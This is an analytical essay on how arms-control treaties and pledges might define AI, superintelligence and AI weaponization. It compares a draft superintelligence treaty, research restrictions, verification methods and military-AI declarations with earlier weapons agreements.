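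Even for that smaller job, the methods are unsettled. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice promise to use "state of the art" methods to model the risks of their most advanced systems, but the code does not define the phrase, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what it means. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor may fail and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can draw up a complete list for a general-purpose system that people use in unpredictable settings.

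### The word "superintelligence"

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. It also defines artificial superintelligence by capability, as any AI whose abilities so far exceed human ones that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

Nobody could safely test a system for this ability, and the draft does not rely on such tests. Parties promise not to develop superintelligence. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce it, they also promise to avoid activities that bring it materially closer, which later articles specify. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence, so the number of training operations serves as a proxy for both the model's ability and its maker's intention.

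The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses quantity as evidence of purpose, but a party can justify an unusual stock by pointing to a permitted use. The draft treaty's definition does not mention a way to rebut the presumption, so a developer with a harmless project would need permission beforehand. That is severe, but inspectors would not have to establish what the developer intended.

Scher and colleagues had difficulty defining "AI" itself. Their definition, adapted from an American whistleblower protection bill, covers computer systems that perform tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. They concede that it may be too broad and that the treaty should not apply to spellcheckers, but they prefer a broad definition because a ban confined to machine learning might encourage researchers to reach superintelligence by another method.

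The United States and China, whose agreement the draft would require, do not yet use the same name for their talks on the subject. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to the term, Axios reported. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement of 26 September, according to The Express Tribune, and said only that it valued Washington's use of the other term. The governments agreed to talk despite the difference, but it could matter later, because a dialogue about superintelligence might be confined to future systems, while a dialogue about AI could cover existing weapons and chip exports.

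### Intention and the crop-monitoring model

Gupta and Reddie also propose a definition of AI weaponization that combines purpose with capability. A system meets the definition if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it has an "objective immediate capability" to do so. Creating an "asymmetric advantage in conflict" also counts, as does materially contributing to any of these effects.

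Gupta and Reddie's definition joins capability and intention with "or", so a system needs to meet only one of the two tests. Gupta and Reddie recognise that intent is hard to prove and becomes clear too late for prevention, so a system that can design new pathogens counts whatever its developer wanted. The study for UNIDIR on anti-satellite weapons similarly added devices with an "inherent capability" to a definition based on design. Before an attack, Gupta and Reddie's definition identifies systems almost entirely by capability. The intention test adds otherwise unremarkable systems that somebody puts to harmful use, which outsiders will usually learn about afterwards.

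To avoid covering most software, Gupta and Reddie require the harm to be immediate or achievable with modest changes to the system. They exclude a crop-monitoring model, for example, because it might in principle learn to recognise military targets, but only after substantial retraining or design changes.

This example is clear only if the retraining is substantial. Gupta and Reddie describe Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training a model to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. With a ready-made set of labelled pictures like that, adapting an ordinary image model would take much less work. A crop-monitoring model could then meet the definition of a weapon because other people had published such a dataset, even though the model's owner had changed nothing.

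The PPWT's phrase "produced or converted" avoids this problem because it depends on whether someone has converted the system, not on how hard that would be. An honest owner can apply this test easily. But the retrained model is a new file that could be stored on the same computer as the original, and an inspector who saw only the original would find a tool for farmers.

A drug-discovery model is a harder case. According to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023), one such model suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours after researchers rewarded it for toxicity, which it normally avoids. Because that change is modest, the original model would probably meet Gupta and Reddie's definition, and any company with a similar one would then own a weaponized system. Somebody would still have to make the chemicals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already covers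 that stage.

The table compares the two tests with the European computing threshold.

| System | "Produced or converted" for attack | Gupta and Reddie | More than 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop-monitoring model | No | No, if retraining is substantial | Almost certainly not |
| Drug-discovery model | No, until someone makes it seek toxicity | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Small model that recognises warships for a missile | Yes | Yes | No |
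| General-purpose model that can write exploits | No | Yes | Depends on its size |

The third row is the best argument for looking beyond computing power. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. No plausible limit on the number of operations used in training would cover them. A purpose test does, but an army at war is unlikely to give up a weapon merely because it meets a definition.

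Other parts of the definition are too broad. Gupta and Reddie intend "asymmetric advantage" to single out systems that could change the outcome of a war, but they include software for intelligence analysis and logistics. Armies buy such software to gain an advantage, so a more successful product is more likely to count as a weapon. Psychological harm includes propaganda and disinformation that a system produces on a scale designed to incite violence or disrupt civic processes. This is narrower than the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's "information weapon", but a government could abuse it in much the same way.

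Gupta and Reddie argue that the lack of a definition has already weakened American policy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that restricted exports of advanced chips and some trained models based on computing power. Within four months the department, under a new administration, announced it would withdraw the framework because it burdened industry and damaged relations with other countries. In December the government allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie think officials could bargain over the thresholds because nobody had specified which harm the thresholds were meant to prevent.

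With an agreed definition, officials would have had to explain why the danger had passed. The definition probably would not have stopped an administration that wanted the sales, just as better wording would not have won American support for the PPWT in 2008.

### Restricted research

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training runs because training methods keep improving, although they acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

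Article VIII of their draft covers research that would "materially advance" progress toward superintelligence or make compliance harder to check. It lists four kinds:

- better methods of training general-purpose models;
- methods of training a model across scattered sites, or of evading the computing limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, remains lawful as long as it does not advance general abilities.

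A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, would sort restricted research into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research under monitoring, but conducting, funding, teaching or publishing "prohibited" research would be illegal. The division could redefine the classes as methods changed, and the draft's emergency procedure for changing computing thresholds would apply to them too.

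The ABM Treaty's standing commission did similar work, but it took six years to agree on the meaning of one phrase, and only two governments and a few missile ranges had to follow the result. Under the draft treaty, thousands of scientists would need to know whether an experiment was allowed before they began it. A quick change to the rules might close a dangerous gap, but it could also make a half-finished project illegal.

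The boundary is vague because the draft applies to improvements that would "significantly" raise a model's capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing it needs, and gives no figure for either. Many projects would also fall on both sides of the boundary. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more capable.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had a similar problem with research on software flaws, and solved much of it by exempting explanations that researchers send to people who can fix the flaw. The draft treaty could not use this solution because, while a supplier who learns of a flaw can remove it, no similar fix exists for a more efficient way to train models.

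Scher and colleagues take their precedents mostly from national law. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was produced, even if a private citizen produced it, and no court has settled whether that is constitutional. American arms export rules also held back private work on cryptography until 1996. The cryptography case counts against the proposal as much as for it, because the same techniques now protect ordinary online payments.

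In his 2026 paper, Scher asks how governments could check compliance, but he does not decide which research they should restrict. He lists 28 possible methods, from rewards for whistleblowers to inspectors stationed inside laboratories. Some have long been used in other fields. For example, the American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Others need development, such as software that reads a laboratory's code and reports only apparent violations, so that inspectors do not see its trade secrets.

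Small experiments are the hardest to find. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers produced about half the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty would not monitor clusters of up to sixteen such chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret programme would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

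Inspectors could also monitor researchers, because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable models. Scher guesses that making this research illegal would reduce it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Monitoring people will be less useful if AI systems come to do most of the research, since software is easy to copy and hard to find.

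Scher also mentions the Wassenaar entry on intrusion software as the closest precedent for one of these methods, multilateral export controls on a category of software. Governments might apply such controls to AI models that can automate research. For limits on research ideas, he refers instead to the American law on nuclear secrets. The Wassenaar controls do not forbid anyone to make or use intrusion software, or even list the software itself, but a treaty against research-capable models would have to cover the models themselves.

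Leaving the definition open also limits what Scher can show about verification. He accepts that how hard it is to classify a chip's work depends on how a treaty defines restricted research. If the parties banned all new training, inspectors could look for signs of it in a data centre's power and memory use, but if they banned only new methods, someone would have to read the code and judge whether the method was new. The broader ban would be easier to check, but it would stop the medical and industrial projects that Scher and colleagues want to encourage.

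### Pledges about military AI

Governments have made more progress with voluntary statements about how their armed forces will use AI. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, at The Hague in February 2023. The United States presented a Political Declaration there and revised it that November.

| Pledge | What states promised | Support | Who declined or was absent |
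|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Responsible military use of AI | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Israel declined; organisers did not invite Russia |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, training and senior oversight | More than 50 states | China and Russia |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Human control, including over nuclear decisions | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
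| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The two presidents | Other nuclear powers took no part |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for AI weapons, testing, clear chains of command | 35 of 85 states present | The United States and China |

The Political Declaration describes artificial intelligence loosely, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. That definition would be unworkable for a ban because it covers much ordinary software. It does little harm in the Declaration, under which armies should test the software and train their staff but don't have to give any of it up.

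Support nevertheless fell from 2024 to 2026, and that year the United States declined a REAIM text for the first time. The change of government in Washington is the likelier explanation, since the new administration prefers fewer limits on AI. A dispute over definitions is an unlikely cause because these documents do not prohibit a class of equipment. Russia has stayed outside the process throughout.

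The Political Declaration that the United States presented in February 2023 promised human control over nuclear decisions, but the November version left the promise out. The Seoul document included it, and China declined to endorse the document. Two months later, at a meeting in Lima, President Xi agreed with President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's refusal in Seoul therefore probably had more to do with the rest of the text, or with the forum, than with this promise.

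The statement from Lima does not define "control". A president who decides within minutes, relying on a warning filtered by software, would still be making the decision. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons face the same difficulty with a person who merely approves targets proposed by a machine. Outsiders could not easily tell such cases from fuller human control. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), point out that an adversary probably could not observe a limit on the role of AI in nuclear command. Still, each government has its own reason to comply, because a machine that launched by mistake would endanger the country that relied on it.

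### Which limits could work

Lamberth and Scharre think a complete ban on military AI is unworkable, and compare it to nineteenth-century states agreeing to "no industrialization". They think governments could prohibit some uses if everyone knew which ones were covered and could check that others complied. Governments would also have to want the ban, which depends on whether the weapon seems more horrible than useful.

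Lamberth and Scharre's historical cases show that a poor definition can ruin a ban. Before the First World War, states banned only poison gas released from projectiles, so Germany could claim to have kept to the wording when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. But they also note that the rules on submarines and aircraft failed because of how the weapons worked in battle, not because states could not define them. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as the law required, exposed itself to the ship's guns.

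Lamberth and Scharre regard the protocol on blinding lasers as a success for a ban based on intended use. Its drafters did not have to predict how powerful lasers would become. But the case gives limited support to a purpose test for AI, because Lamberth and Scharre themselves say that arms control works best on weapons of little military value, and armed forces expect a great deal from AI.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest several ways to check a limit on military AI. Inspectors could examine the software, but its owner could update it after they left. States could restrict the hardware used to train large models, but this would not affect the small models already in use on the battlefield. They could also regulate physical features, for example by banning all small armed drones, not just autonomous ones. The INF Treaty took this approach when it banned both conventional and nuclear missiles.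 The idea was more promising in 2023 than it is now, because armies have come to depend on such drones in the war in Ukraine, and Lamberth and Scharre warn that weapons already in service are harder to ban.

Finally, states could regulate observable behaviour. Reinhold and Reuter object that analysts can apply some definitions of cyber weapons only after an attack, and the same objection applies to the half of Gupta and Reddie's definition that concerns intention. A rule about observable behaviour does not require states to classify the software beforehand, although they can still enforce it only after someone breaks it.

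Much of the other literature is about how to check compliance. *AI Verification* (2021), which Mittelsteadt wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out possible mechanisms. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), starts from the premise that an agreement may be politically possible only if states can verify it, and makes pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification will be.

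Lamberth and Scharre's most practical proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous ships, modelled on the 1972 agreement that committed the American and Soviet navies to avoiding dangerous manoeuvres near each other. It might specify how uncrewed vessels should behave near other ships and how armed ones should signal before using force. Other navies could observe whether the vessels followed these rules, and governments could use whatever software they liked.

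Such a rule could still break down by accident. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany refrained from bombing each other's cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London in August 1940. Britain then bombed Berlin, and the restraint ended. An autonomous ship that misread a fishing boat could start a similar exchange, and a software update could change its behaviour overnight. The parties would need both a rule about what the ship should do and a quick way to explain errors to each other.
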